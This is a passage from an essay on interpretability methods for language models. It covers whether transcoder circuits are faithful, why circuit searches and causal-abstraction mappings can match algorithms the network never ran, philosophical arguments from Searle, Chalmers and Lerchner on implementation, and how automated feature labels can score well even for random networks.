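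The penalty on active features favours memorisation because the network's own method needs three active features for the repeated list, one for each 1, while the memorised version needs one. Olah found that memorising features form only when the data contain repeats and the loss rewards sparsity.

The memorised feature and the network give the same output for the repeated list, but they can differ on lists close to it. Suppose the feature adds up the first three numbers, subtracts 2 and writes the result in all three places. (Olah's feature has this form, but these settings are made up.) Given 1, 1, 1, it writes 1, 1, 1. If the first number drops to 0.9, the network outputs 0.9, 1, 1, but the feature alone writes 0.9, 0.9, 0.9. In the transcoder, each of the three outputs depends on all three inputs, although in the network each depends on only one.

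The Jacobian is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Olah added a term to the loss that penalised differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the network's. The memorised feature disappeared, although some other features were still slightly off. Olah doesn't recommend forcing a perfect match in real networks, because neurons that take part in several features would blur the Jacobian.

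Internet text contains many repeated passages, such as famous quotations and software licences. If a graph shows a language model reciting one of these from a single feature, the network may have memorised the passage. But the graph would look the same if the transcoder had memorised it while the network put it together by more general steps.

### A transcoder that skipped a step

The second toy example threatens claims about reasoning more directly, because the transcoder loses an intermediate step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) uses a network with hand-set weights. The network takes four inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each either 1 or −1, and computes whether both *a* ≠ *b* and *c* ≠ *d*.

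In the first layer, one neuron computes ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1), which is 1 if *a* is 1 and *b* is −1, and 0 otherwise. Three similar neurons cover the other ways a pair can differ. The second layer has a single neuron, which adds these four results, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. Its output is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly using only eight features, all in the first layer. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes. The eight features wrote the intermediate results into the first layer's output and the final answer directly into the second's. The transcoder's circuit has separate paths from the inputs to the intermediate results and to the answer, with no path from the intermediate results to the answer, whereas in the network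 the answer depends only on the intermediate results.

An intervention can tell the two apart. Take *a* = 1, *b* = −1, *c* = 1 and *d* = −1, so that the answer is 1. Setting the first neuron to 0 makes the second layer compute 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, which changes the network's answer to 0. If the transcoder's circuit were right, the answer would stay at 1. With the spider prompt, the worry was that the account had two hops when the network might have taken a shortcut. Here the account shows a shortcut although the network takes two hops, so an unfaithful account can also lead researchers to deny that a network reasons, in the weak sense, when it does.

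The loss function encourages this rewriting. A feature that writes with strength 1 to one layer has a |*D*| of 1, and one that writes with strength 1 to four layers has a |*D*| of √4 = 2. Four separate features that each write to one layer have a total of 4, so the penalty is smaller when one early feature writes to all four layers. Because tanh levels off, this advantage is even larger.

Researchers adopted cross-layer transcoders because, when a network repeats a feature across layers, transcoders trained on each layer separately find it many times. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues' per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven steps between Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into features in the first layer. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features alternately strengthening each other, and the cross-layer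 graph lost this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues said that if the network does this, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful.

The 2026 paper also looked for signs of skipped steps in real language models. In GPT-2, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had them spread evenly across layers. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, completes the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" from the MIT software licence with "sell". The per-layer circuit combined features for words about selling with general features for lists of present-tense verbs. The cross-layer circuit ran almost directly from the words of the prompt to the answer, as if the network had looked up the line.

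When the researchers inhibited the verb features, the network wrote "selling" instead of "sell", and the same change had a similar effect with a licence they had invented. This supports the part of the per-layer circuit that involves the verb features. It doesn't prove the rest of the circuit, because nobody knows the true mechanism and a per-layer transcoder might add steps that the network doesn't use. The paper calls its evidence from real models preliminary.

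### Many circuits for one behaviour

Researchers who look for circuits without a transcoder have a related problem. They often start with the network's own components, which are attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) and MLP blocks. A program then tests the connections between them one by one, removing each connection whose removal changes the output by less than a set amount, and the connections that remain form the circuit.

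Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) applied this method to a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The network has to output D after a sequence like A B C D … A B C. They used prompts made of rarer or more common words, repeated each search three times, and found 75 circuits across five language models. The circuits for rare words looked different from those for common words and were larger. These differences alone could suggest that the networks copy rare words by a special mechanism.

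The evidence didn't support this. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest network, the connections shared by most of the word groups were enough to reach at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with the same kind of words gave different circuits. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search samples from a large set of circuits that do the same job. A network often has several connections that can replace one another. Once the search has removed one of them, it has to keep another, and a tiny difference in the prompts can determine which one it removes.

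To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue in the prompt. They first confirmed that six of these networks used different components for the two rules, and their tests found the difference in those six. Their results are about connections between whole components, and it is an open question whether circuits made of features vary in the same way.

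Many researchers test a circuit while keeping all of its components' outgoing connections, including those outside the circuit. Makou and colleagues also found that this flawed method made circuits look up to 85 percentage points more accurate than they were with only their own connections. Because the search drops connections that others can replace, a connection's absence from a published circuit is poor evidence that the network doesn't use it.

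Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network small enough that they could test every possible circuit. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. After cutting out different parts of the network, they found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. For example, XOR can be computed as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Each circuit had 535.8 consistent readings on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

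Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could determine a single value for it. By the usual standards of the field, the explanation of this network is not identifiable. The median number of explanations rose with network size, from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Méloux and colleagues also trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

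The 85 circuits had passed only a test of their outputs, run with the rest of the network removed. A part that can compute XOR by itself may contribute little to the answer when the whole network is running, so this result mostly shows how weak the test is. Méloux and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which they intervened on the neurons and checked whether the network responded as a proposed algorithm would. They tried only two algorithms, but 159 ways of locating them in the network passed perfectly.

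It is hard to say how bad the problem is in a language model. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to about four, perhaps because the network had less capacity to spare for each. Language models learn many more tasks but are also much larger.

### Does it have to be the same mechanism?

Olah has a partial answer to these worries. Different sorting algorithms all produce the same sorted list, but two programs that also have the same contents in memory after every step are probably running the same algorithm. Similarly, a transcoder has to match the output of every MLP block, so it can't replace a twenty-layer computation with an arbitrary one that gives the same final output. This is a stricter requirement than the one on Méloux and colleagues' 85 circuits, which only had to get the final answer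 right.

This limits how far a replacement can drift, but perhaps not enough. The transcoder in the second toy example matched the output of both layers on every possible input and still lost the connection between them. A cross-layer feature can skip intermediate steps because it can read from an early layer and write to a late one. Losing one connection is enough to give the wrong answer about whether a network computes "Texas" as an intermediate step before "Austin".

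A different reply is that researchers may not need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions. An account that predicts what a network will do and helps people control it may be all they want. Williams and colleagues' point about organs, cells and molecules also applies here, because two accounts can divide up one mechanism differently and both be faithful.

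Olah therefore separates faithfulness from simplicity. A transcoder may describe a mechanism correctly but use thousands of small features where a few would do. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues think something like this happens with addition. Other researchers have evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of trigonometry, whereas attribution graphs show separate features for particular combinations of digits. The graphs may describe each sum correctly but miss the pattern common to all of them.

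Whether this reply works depends on what the researchers claim. If they want to make a network write "selling" instead of "sell", they can use any account that predicts which features to change. But if they say that a network gets from Dallas to Austin through Texas, they are claiming that the answer depends on an intermediate step. An account with only a direct path from Dallas to Austin contradicts that claim, and the two imply different results when researchers replace "Texas".

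### What to look for in a paper

Before accepting that an account is faithful, a reader can check the following:

1. Did the researchers intervene on the original network? If they only ran the replacement model, they have learned about the replacement model.
2. How far downstream did they look? An effect on the very next feature may be guaranteed. An effect on a feature several steps later, or on the output, could have failed to appear.
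3. What did they choose after seeing the results? If they picked the layer or the strength that gave the largest effect, they should show what happened with other choices, and whether changing unrelated features by the same amount does nothing.
4. How much of the answer comes from error nodes on this prompt, and could the interesting part be in the attention that they held fixed? An average over other prompts doesn't settle either question.
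5. Did they test the final diagram, with only the connections it contains? A good score for the full graph, or for whole components, says little about the handful of boxes in the figure.
6. Did they look for paths that the diagram leaves out, such as a shortcut past the middle step of a two-hop account?
7. Does the middle step also turn up with a different kind of transcoder, or after a second training run? The features needn't be identical, but if "Texas" disappears, the researchers should find out why.

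A proposed mechanism supported by a good graph and matching outputs may be right even if no one has tested it with interventions. Until someone does, the claim "the network performs two-hop reasoning" should read "the replacement model performs two-hop reasoning, and the network gives the same answer".

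## Checking whether the network runs the algorithm ascribed to it

If researchers show that their account is faithful, so that changing the "spider" pattern in Claude has the predicted effects all the way to the output, they will usually go on to say that Claude runs an algorithm that first finds the animal and then looks up its number of legs. Searle came to believe that nobody could discover an algorithm inside a machine, because people read computation into physical events. If people can read any algorithm into any object, even the weak reading of "reasoning" is empty, because it would be as true of a wall as of Claude.

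### The wall behind Searle

Searle's 1990 address *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* starts from Alan Turing's definition of computation, in which a machine moves along a tape, changing 0s to 1s and 1s to 0s. A home computer contains voltages that people treat as 0s and 1s, rather than a tape with actual 0s and 1s on it. Other things could serve the same purpose. Ned Block described logic gates made of cats, mice and cheese, and Zenon Pylyshyn suggested a group of trained pigeons. People who think the brain is a computer liked this implication because it meant that the material didn't matter.

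Searle objected that if a computer is anything we can describe in 0s and 1s, then stomachs are computers, and so is the state of Kansas. On that definition, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of movements among its molecules had the same structure as the program, and a big enough wall would be running every program.

Searle expected that a tighter definition of computation could exclude the wall, but he thought a deeper problem would remain, because being a 0 isn't a physical property like having mass. An object in nature might have the shape of a chair, but it would function as a chair only if someone used it or regarded it as one. Similarly, neuroscientists might find events in Searle's brain with the same structure as the text editor vi, but on his view, calling those events a computation would be a further claim. The Chinese room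 was supposed to show that symbols don't have meaning on their own, and Searle now went further by arguing that physical facts alone don't make something a symbol.

Searle admitted that this raised a puzzle, because we do explain what computers do by their programs. For example, pressing a key has a certain effect because the machine is running vi and not emacs. He compared this to saying that a book begins with happy families because it is *Anna Karenina*. Such explanations work because an author or a programmer put the pattern there. The program has no causal powers beyond those of the hardware. Searle thought that finding the pattern explained nothing where nobody had programmed anything, as in the brain.

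Claude falls partly on each side of this division. Engineers decided which voltages represent which numbers and which numbers represent which pieces of text, but no engineer wrote an algorithm that goes from webs to spiders to legs. Searle would presumably say that the two-hop account, like his example of the vi pattern in his brain, describes a real pattern that we choose to call a computation. He accepts that people who know such a pattern can predict later stages from earlier ones.

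Researchers could accept all of this and claim only that events in Claude have the structure of a two-hop algorithm. The weak reading needs only that claim, as long as Claude could have lacked the structure. The wall example is therefore a bigger threat to interpretability than the point about chairs, because if everything has every structure, we learn nothing about Claude from the claim that it has this one.

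### Why the wall doesn't run WordStar

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, answered both Searle and Hilary Putnam, who had made a similar but more detailed argument. Putnam had labelled the successive states of an object such as a rock to fit a program, much like the labels that made the warming rock flip between 0 and 1. Chalmers made the objection to such labels more precise, arguing that a system runs a program only if each step *would* follow whenever the system was in the state before it, however it got there. This includes steps that don't come up in a particular run. Putnam had matched only a single run, or trace, of the program. If someone had pressed a different key, WordStar would have done something different, and there is no reason to think that the wall's molecules would have changed to match.

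Chalmers then tried to rescue Putnam's argument, and found that an object needs surprisingly little to satisfy this requirement. An object runs every program that takes no input if it contains a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Such a program can only follow a fixed sequence from each starting point, so we can label the clock's ticks with the steps of the sequence and use a different dial setting for each starting point.

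An object can less easily count as running a program that takes inputs, because the program's next state depends on the input. But an object that records all its inputs can still qualify. Chalmers imagined one machine that outputs 0 whatever number it receives, and another that does a long calculation to find out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If we add a dial and a recorder to the first machine, and label each possible record with the state the prime tester would be in after the same inputs, all the required conditionals hold. By this definition, the first machine tests numbers for primality, even though it only records them.

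Chalmers revised the definition to take account of the parts of a state. In the new version, a program's state is a list of values, each value has its own region of the physical system, and the conditionals must hold for every combination of values. A simple recorder fails this test because combining one part from one history with another part from a different history usually leads to the wrong next state. A recorder could get every combination right without doing the real computation only if each part copied all the others at every step. With three parts, the records would triple in length at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long after 100 steps.

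No real wall could do this, so Chalmers thought it almost certain that Searle's wall doesn't run WordStar. He was still unhappy that an impossibly large object would pass, and suggested also requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he left the details open. He accepted that computation depends on an observer in one harmless sense, since a computer can run several programs at once and we choose which to talk about. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, regards such cases as a problem for the theory that running the right program is enough for a mind, since one object might then have several minds. They are less of a problem for someone who only wants to know what a network computes.

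*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) replies to Chalmers by defending a weaker claim than Putnam's, that every open physical system goes through the trace of a program over a limited time. This matters if we want to know what makes a system conscious. Chalmers mentions Tim Maudlin's puzzle about whether blocking a connection that a system isn't using could change what the system experiences. Blocking it would change what the system would have done in other circumstances, but it is hard to believe that it would change the experience. Interpretability researchers can leave this puzzle to others, because they want an algorithm that predicts what Claude would do in other circumstances.

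### Lerchner's mapmaker

*The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026) revives Searle's argument to conclude that no program could make a machine conscious. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind but states that his findings don't reflect the company's views, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026).

Lerchner distinguishes discretization from alphabetization, which people tend to confuse. A transistor settles at a stable voltage by itself, which is discretization. Someone must also decide that a whole range of voltages counts as the same symbol, such as "1", which is alphabetization. Because of that decision, a change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts makes no difference to the computation, even though it is a real physical event. Lerchner calls whoever makes the decision the mapmaker, and argues that the mapmaker must already have experiences, because concepts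 come from experience and symbols get their meaning from concepts. He concludes that computation presupposes consciousness and therefore can't produce it. He thinks this is just as true of neural networks, since their vectors are lists of numbers from a finite set that engineers defined.

To show that physics doesn't determine what a machine computes, Lerchner imagines a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. We could read the series as a melody, as the same melody backwards, or as stock prices, and nothing in the voltages favours one reading.

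This is true of Lerchner's device, but the device takes no input. Chalmers had already set such systems aside because almost any labels fit them. Researchers can give a network a different prompt, or insert a state from another run, and most labels then no longer fit. The forward melody and the stock prices are also different names for the same sequence of steps. Whether we call a pattern in Claude "spider" or "item 17", swapping it for the "ant" pattern still changes the answer from 8 to 6. Lerchner's example is a good reason to ask what justifies the names, but it doesn't show that we choose the steps.

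Piccinini's theory defines digits as states that the machine's own parts distinguish, so it might seem not to need a mapmaker. Lerchner answers that a machine can have stable states, but a mapmaker outside it must still group them into a finite alphabet. However, if the next logic gate responds to 2.0 and 2.1 volts in the same way, the machine already treats them alike. Engineers designed it to do so, but it still does when nobody is interpreting it.

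Lerchner's conclusion about consciousness also depends on the premise that only something with experiences can have concepts. Critics can fairly complain that this comes close to assuming the conclusion. Lerchner anticipates the objection that clustering algorithms form abstractions without any experience, and replies that they find only an address in a mathematical space, and that it takes the experience of red to turn a cluster into the concept of redness. This reply repeats the premise without giving a reason to accept it.

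Others will object that a robot's computations, unlike a simulated storm, have effects in the world. Lerchner answers that voltages move the robot's arm regardless of what they represent, and that a weather model doesn't become the atmosphere when someone connects it to live sensors. But one could equally say that ion flows move a human arm regardless of what they represent. Lerchner thinks the human case is different because human concepts are physical states of a living body, so this reply also depends on his theory of concepts.

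Lerchner accepts that neural networks can model complex relational structure. The weak reading of "two-hop reasoning" is a claim about such structure, so someone could accept it and still agree with everything he says about consciousness.

### Swapping an intermediate sum

Causal abstraction is a formal version of Chalmers's requirement used in interpretability research. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) explains that an algorithm is an abstraction of a network if the network's states can be mapped to the algorithm's so that interventions on one have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the other.

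Take an algorithm that adds three numbers in two steps:

*s* = *a* + *b*

output = *s* + *c*

Researchers who think that a network works this way, and that they have found the activations that hold *s*, can test both ideas together:

1. They run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record those activations. According to the algorithm, *s* is 9.
2. They run it on (1, 2, 3), where the normal answer is 6, but insert the recorded activations in place of the ones it would have had.
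3. They compare the output with the algorithm's. With *s* set to 9 and *c* still 3, the algorithm gives 12.

This is called an interchange intervention. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps, over many pairs of inputs, in which the network's output matches the algorithm's:

*IIA* = matching outputs / all swaps

These two inputs make a poor test, because the network would also output 12 if the activations held *b* + *c*. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so replacing any two numbers in the second run with their counterparts from the first raises the total by 6. Taking the activations from a run on (10, 20, 30) instead avoids the problem.

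| What the activations really hold | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after a swap from (10, 20, 30) |
|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 33 |
| *a* + *c* | 12 | 42 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 51 |
| The final answer | 15 | 60 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 | 6 |

The test combines *s* from one run with *c* from another, because Chalmers's definition requires the right result for every combination of values. A network that got every ordinary sum right could still fail the test.

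In the simplest case, some neurons represent only *s*, and researchers can swap their activations. But networks usually spread a variable over many neurons that also do other things. Researchers therefore first convert a layer's activations *h* into new numbers, φ(*h*), with an invertible function φ. They assign some of these numbers to *s*, replace those with their values from the other run, convert everything back with φ⁻¹, and let the network continue.

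Researchers don't know the right φ in advance. A common method, distributed alignment search, by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, trains φ so that the network's outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. Researchers then measure how often the outputs match on new swaps. The original version used a linear φ, which amounts to rotating the space of activations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear, and researchers who expect a network to store something in a more complicated way have a reason to allow more complicated mappings.

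### When the mapping can be anything

A flexible mapping can supply a step that the network never performed. Suppose a layer has only copied *a*, *b* and *c*, without adding anything, and we choose a φ that describes *a* and *b* by their sum and the difference *b* − *a*. On (1, 2, 3), the sum is 3 and the difference is 1. If we replace the sum with 9 from the other run and convert back, the layer holds (4, 5, 3), because 4 and 5 add up to 9 and differ by 1. The network then outputs 12, whatever order it adds them in. It passes the test even though φ, not the layer, computed *a* + *b*.

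Sutter and colleagues proved that, with no limit on φ, something like this is possible for practically any algorithm. Their theorem covers every network and every algorithm that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- For every possible output, each layer has some activations that would lead to it.
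- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match them to the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

They think these conditions mostly hold in practice, and prove that an untrained transformer almost surely meets the second, if one ignores rounding. Since each layer's activations identify the whole input, φ can in effect compute the algorithm's variables from them. After the swap, φ⁻¹ only has to produce activations that make the network output the algorithm's answer.

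Chalmers's prime tester passes in the same way. The recorder stores the whole input, and the calculation is done in assigning the labels. Chalmers ruled this out by requiring each value to have its own region of the machine, and he pointed out that without a condition like this, requiring a state to have parts adds no constraint. Causal abstraction still requires separate groups of numbers for separate variables, but it applies this requirement only after φ has mixed the activations. If φ is unrestricted, the separation is in the mapping and need not exist in the network.

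The theorem proves only that such a mapping exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether they could find one by training. They started with a small network that receives four items and outputs whether the first two match if and only if the last two do, which it got right more than 99% of the time. They tested one algorithm that first checks both pairs and then compares the results, and another that checks only the left pair as a separate step. With a non-linear mapping, the accuracy for both algorithms was close to perfect in every layer. With linear mappings, it was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which a researcher might have mistaken for a discovery about where the network checks the pairs.

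When Sutter and colleagues gave the network random weights instead of trained ones, the most complex mapping still reached over 80% accuracy. But for an algorithm that just copies the first item, accuracy stayed near 50% with every type of mapping, which is chance on a task with two possible answers. They suspect that their non-linear mapping was too small for this algorithm. So they didn't match every algorithm in practice, although the theorem implies that this is possible in principle.

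They also used Pythia, a family of language models, and sentences in which one person gives something to another. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and the text continues "Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABBA, as they do here, or ABAB. Replacing its value with the value from an ABAB sentence should change the answer to "Kristi".

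Only the two larger networks, with 160 and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. But Sutter and colleagues could match the algorithm to networks of all sizes, including two smaller ones. The match was perfect for untrained networks. It was worse for the small networks after training, perhaps because late training had made their activations harder for the mapping to use.

The mapping had learned a procedure for working out who received a mango, which the random weights don't contain, so these scores can't be evidence that the untrained networks ran the algorithm. Anyone who reports a high interchange-intervention accuracy therefore has to say what kind of mapping they allowed, and why.

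### Which mappings to allow

Researchers usually allow only linear mappings, and Sutter and colleagues agree that their general result doesn't hold under this restriction. A linear mapping can't by itself compute whether two items match, so if researchers find a variable for that using one, the network must have done most of the computation.

The way transformers are built also gives researchers a reason to allow only linear mappings. An MLP block starts by multiplying the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, so whatever a linear mapping can find is also easy for the network's next step to use. But Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly, and a linear search could miss these. If researchers only allow linear mappings, they also can't use the success of those mappings to prove that networks store everything linearly.

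Linear mappings can also be too permissive. The φ that turned *a* and *b* into their sum and difference was linear, and it still found a sum that the network hadn't computed. This can happen whenever the proposed step is itself linear. Testing rival algorithms would have exposed the problem, because another linear mapping would have found *b* + *c* in the same layer. In the experiments with names, linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy on the task, and Sutter and colleagues take this as a sign that even linear mappings may partly learn the task.

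Another idea is to allow non-linear mappings but prefer simple ones. Researchers had the same debate earlier about probes, small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to compute the variable instead of just reading it. Researchers proposed several ways to measure a probe's complexity or its capacity to memorise, but never agreed on how complex a probe could be before its results stopped being evidence about the network. Sutter and colleagues don't offer a limit for mappings either, and recommend deciding case by case.

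Comparing networks may be easier than fixing a limit on the mapping's complexity. Sutter and colleagues followed the 410-million-parameter Pythia network through its training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer mapping was nearly perfectly accurate from the start, so its success is not evidence of what the network learned. Mappings with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only as training went on, and the accuracy of linear mappings rose roughly in step with the network's own performance. Researchers can at least run the same search on an untrained copy of the network and subtract the accuracy the mapping reaches there. Sutter and colleagues say that results like these incline them towards linear mappings, but that they can't formally justify this intuition.

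The comparison doesn't help us choose between two algorithms that the trained network might have learned, but sometimes we don't need to choose. A network that checks both pairs of items also checks the left pair, so both algorithms for that task could be correct. Williams and colleagues welcome causal abstraction because it lets descriptions at different levels serve different purposes. But this tolerance for multiple descriptions can't extend to algorithms ascribed to untrained networks.

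The best-justified restriction is that the mapping must work on new inputs. Chalmers objected that the labels on Putnam's rock fitted only what had already happened, and a mapping that works only on the examples used to train it has the same fault. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained the mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, and its accuracy on the new names was low. An algorithm for finding who received something should work for any name. If the mapping works only for the names it was trained on, the researchers haven't shown that the network runs that algorithm.

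Testing the mapping on held-out examples isn't enough if they are of the same kind as the ones used to fit it. The scores for untrained networks also came from held-out examples like these. The test examples have to differ in ways that shouldn't matter to the algorithm, and researchers have to decide which ways those are. If the mapping fails on them, the network may still have a general mechanism that the mapping didn't capture because it was fitted on too few names.

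The "ant" swap in Claude is fairly safe from the objection about unrestricted mappings, because the researchers found the patterns by a general method and didn't train a mapping to produce the answer 6. Many of their swaps on other two-hop prompts failed, whereas Sutter and colleagues matched their algorithm perfectly to untrained language models. A trained non-linear mapping might have scored higher on Claude but given us less evidence of how Claude reasons. Where a swap failed, the patterns may have captured only part of the middle term, or Claude may have taken a shortcut, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

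## Checking what a feature's label shows

Suppose a claim has passed every check so far. The network goes through an intermediate state between the input "Dallas" and the answer "Austin", and swapping that state changes the answer as the researchers predicted. Someone still had to choose the label "Texas" for that state. If the label is wrong, the network may still take two hops, but they differ from the ones shown in the diagram.

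### How a feature gets its name

Researchers often extract features with a sparse autoencoder. It resembles a transcoder, but it tries to reproduce the activations it receives instead of predicting an MLP block's output, and it uses only a few features from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *zₘdₘ*

Here *x* is the activation vector, *d*₁ is the direction of feature 1, and *z*₁ is how active that feature is. Nearly all the *z*s are zero at any moment. After training, the features have numbers but no names, and there are far too many to name by hand, so researchers usually have a language model name them.

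Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a typical procedure. For each feature, they collected up to 15 passages on which it was most active and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write a label describing the concept behind them. They then assembled 100 passages, half that activated the feature and half chosen at random from those that didn't. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini used the label to predict which passages activated the feature. The label's score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing would score about 0.5.

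Some features get their names differently. Researchers named the "spider" pattern in Claude after the word it makes Claude more likely to produce later.

### High scores for bad labels

Suppose a feature is active only where a text mentions Texas, but the language model labels it "places in the United States". All 50 activating passages fit this label. If three of the 50 random passages mention another American place, the second model wrongly predicts that the feature is active in those three, and the label scores 0.97. If the random passages were replaced with 50 passages about Ohio and Florida, the label would score 0.50. The test rarely catches a label that is too broad, because few random passages fit the label without activating the feature.

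A label that is too narrow scores lower. If the label is "Dallas" and only 20 of the 50 activating passages mention Dallas, the score is (20 + 50) / 100 = 0.70. But a researcher who looks only at the passages with the highest activations might find Dallas in all of them.

One can test directly for broad labels by generating new passages that fit the label and checking whether they activate the feature. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) lists eight features whose labels scored above 0.9 although none of the new passages activated them. For three of the eight, this may be because the passages began immediately with the relevant words. The score can also be too low. Some features that activated reliably on new passages had labels scoring 0.6 or less, even though most of them made sense to a human reader.

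With a bigger dictionary, one "Texas" feature may split into several, such as one for Texas in addresses and one for Texas in football reports. If a researcher finds one of these and labels it "Texas", the label is true of every passage that activates the feature, but removing that feature would leave the others in place.

Features also vary with the random numbers from which training starts. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) cites a study in which only about 30% of the features in large autoencoders had a match after retraining. In the paper's own 15-feature autoencoder, 93.3% did. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that stable features, which reappear after retraining, were about 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to have a perfect label score.

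### Labels for networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, labelled features from networks full of random numbers. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained network;
- the network before any training;
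- the trained network with random numbers of similar size in place of all its weights;
- the same, but with the original embeddings, which are the vectors that tokens start out as;
- a control, in which the trained network received a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that two occurrences of "small" had nothing in common.

Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each label to predict whether marked tokens in a passage would activate the feature. Labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones in many of the comparisons, and only the control scored clearly worse.

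Layers with random weights haven't learned anything, but they also don't destroy the patterns in their input. Suppose a layer receives the sum of two directions and multiplies it by a matrix of random weights, *W*:

*W*(*z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂) = *z*₁(*Wd*₁) + *z*₂(*Wd*₂)

The multiplication changes the directions but not the *z*s, so an autoencoder can still find a feature for each token. Real layers do more than multiply, and Heap and colleagues leave open how much of their result this effect explains.

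Their examples fit the explanation. All nine features that they show from random versions of the largest network each respond to a single token, such as "tasks", "papers" or "Fest", but some of the labels are much broader. One feature responds to "Stark", as in Tony Stark and Starkville, and Llama labeled it as nouns for "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something".

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens, using the entropy

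*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of the activity on each token. A feature that is active only on "Stark" has an *H* of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an *H* of 3. In the trained networks *H* rose in later layers, while in the random ones it stayed low. Some features in the trained network had both a high *H* and a label that predicted them well. In the random networks, labels got worse as *H* rose. The trained networks did contain features that the random ones lacked, but the average scores hid them.

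Commenters in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* gave a similar explanation, that single-token features are the easiest to label. One quoted a control that Anthropic ran in 2023 on a one-layer network with random weights. The control also produced features for single tokens, such as "span" and "nature", but the researchers couldn't find sensible labels for the others. A method that reads individual dimensions of a network's vectors, without an autoencoder, is better at distinguishing trained networks from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports that its search of three random networks yielded one feature out of a possible 600, which responded to an incoherent set of tokens including "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo".

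So the result is a good reason to distrust average label scores, and Heap and colleagues claim no more than that. It is weak evidence against the two-hop examples. A feature that responds only to the token "Texas" would be inactive on a prompt about the state containing Dallas, because the prompt doesn't include that word.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised the dictionary instead. In one version, they kept each feature's direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Labels for these features scored 0.87, against 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. The near-random dictionary did as well as the ordinary autoencoder when the researchers swapped feature values to make the network place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about Paris.

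However, a minimum similarity of 0.8 still leaves considerable room for learning. A direction can have a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with another direction at right angles to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A similarity of 0.6 is high, since two random directions in the network's 2,304 dimensions usually have a similarity close to 0. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell from over 0.7 to about 0.6, which is still high enough to show that a successful edit is weak evidence for a label.

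### Vehicles and contents

Searle held that a computer's symbols have meaning only for the people who program and use it. Feature labeling seems to support him, since people wrote the passages that activate a feature, and a person or a model reads them and names it. Heap and colleagues, for example, found a feature for the token "papers" in an untrained network, and Llama's label for it mentioned written documents. The network had learned nothing about documents, and the word "papers" refers to them only because English speakers use it that way.

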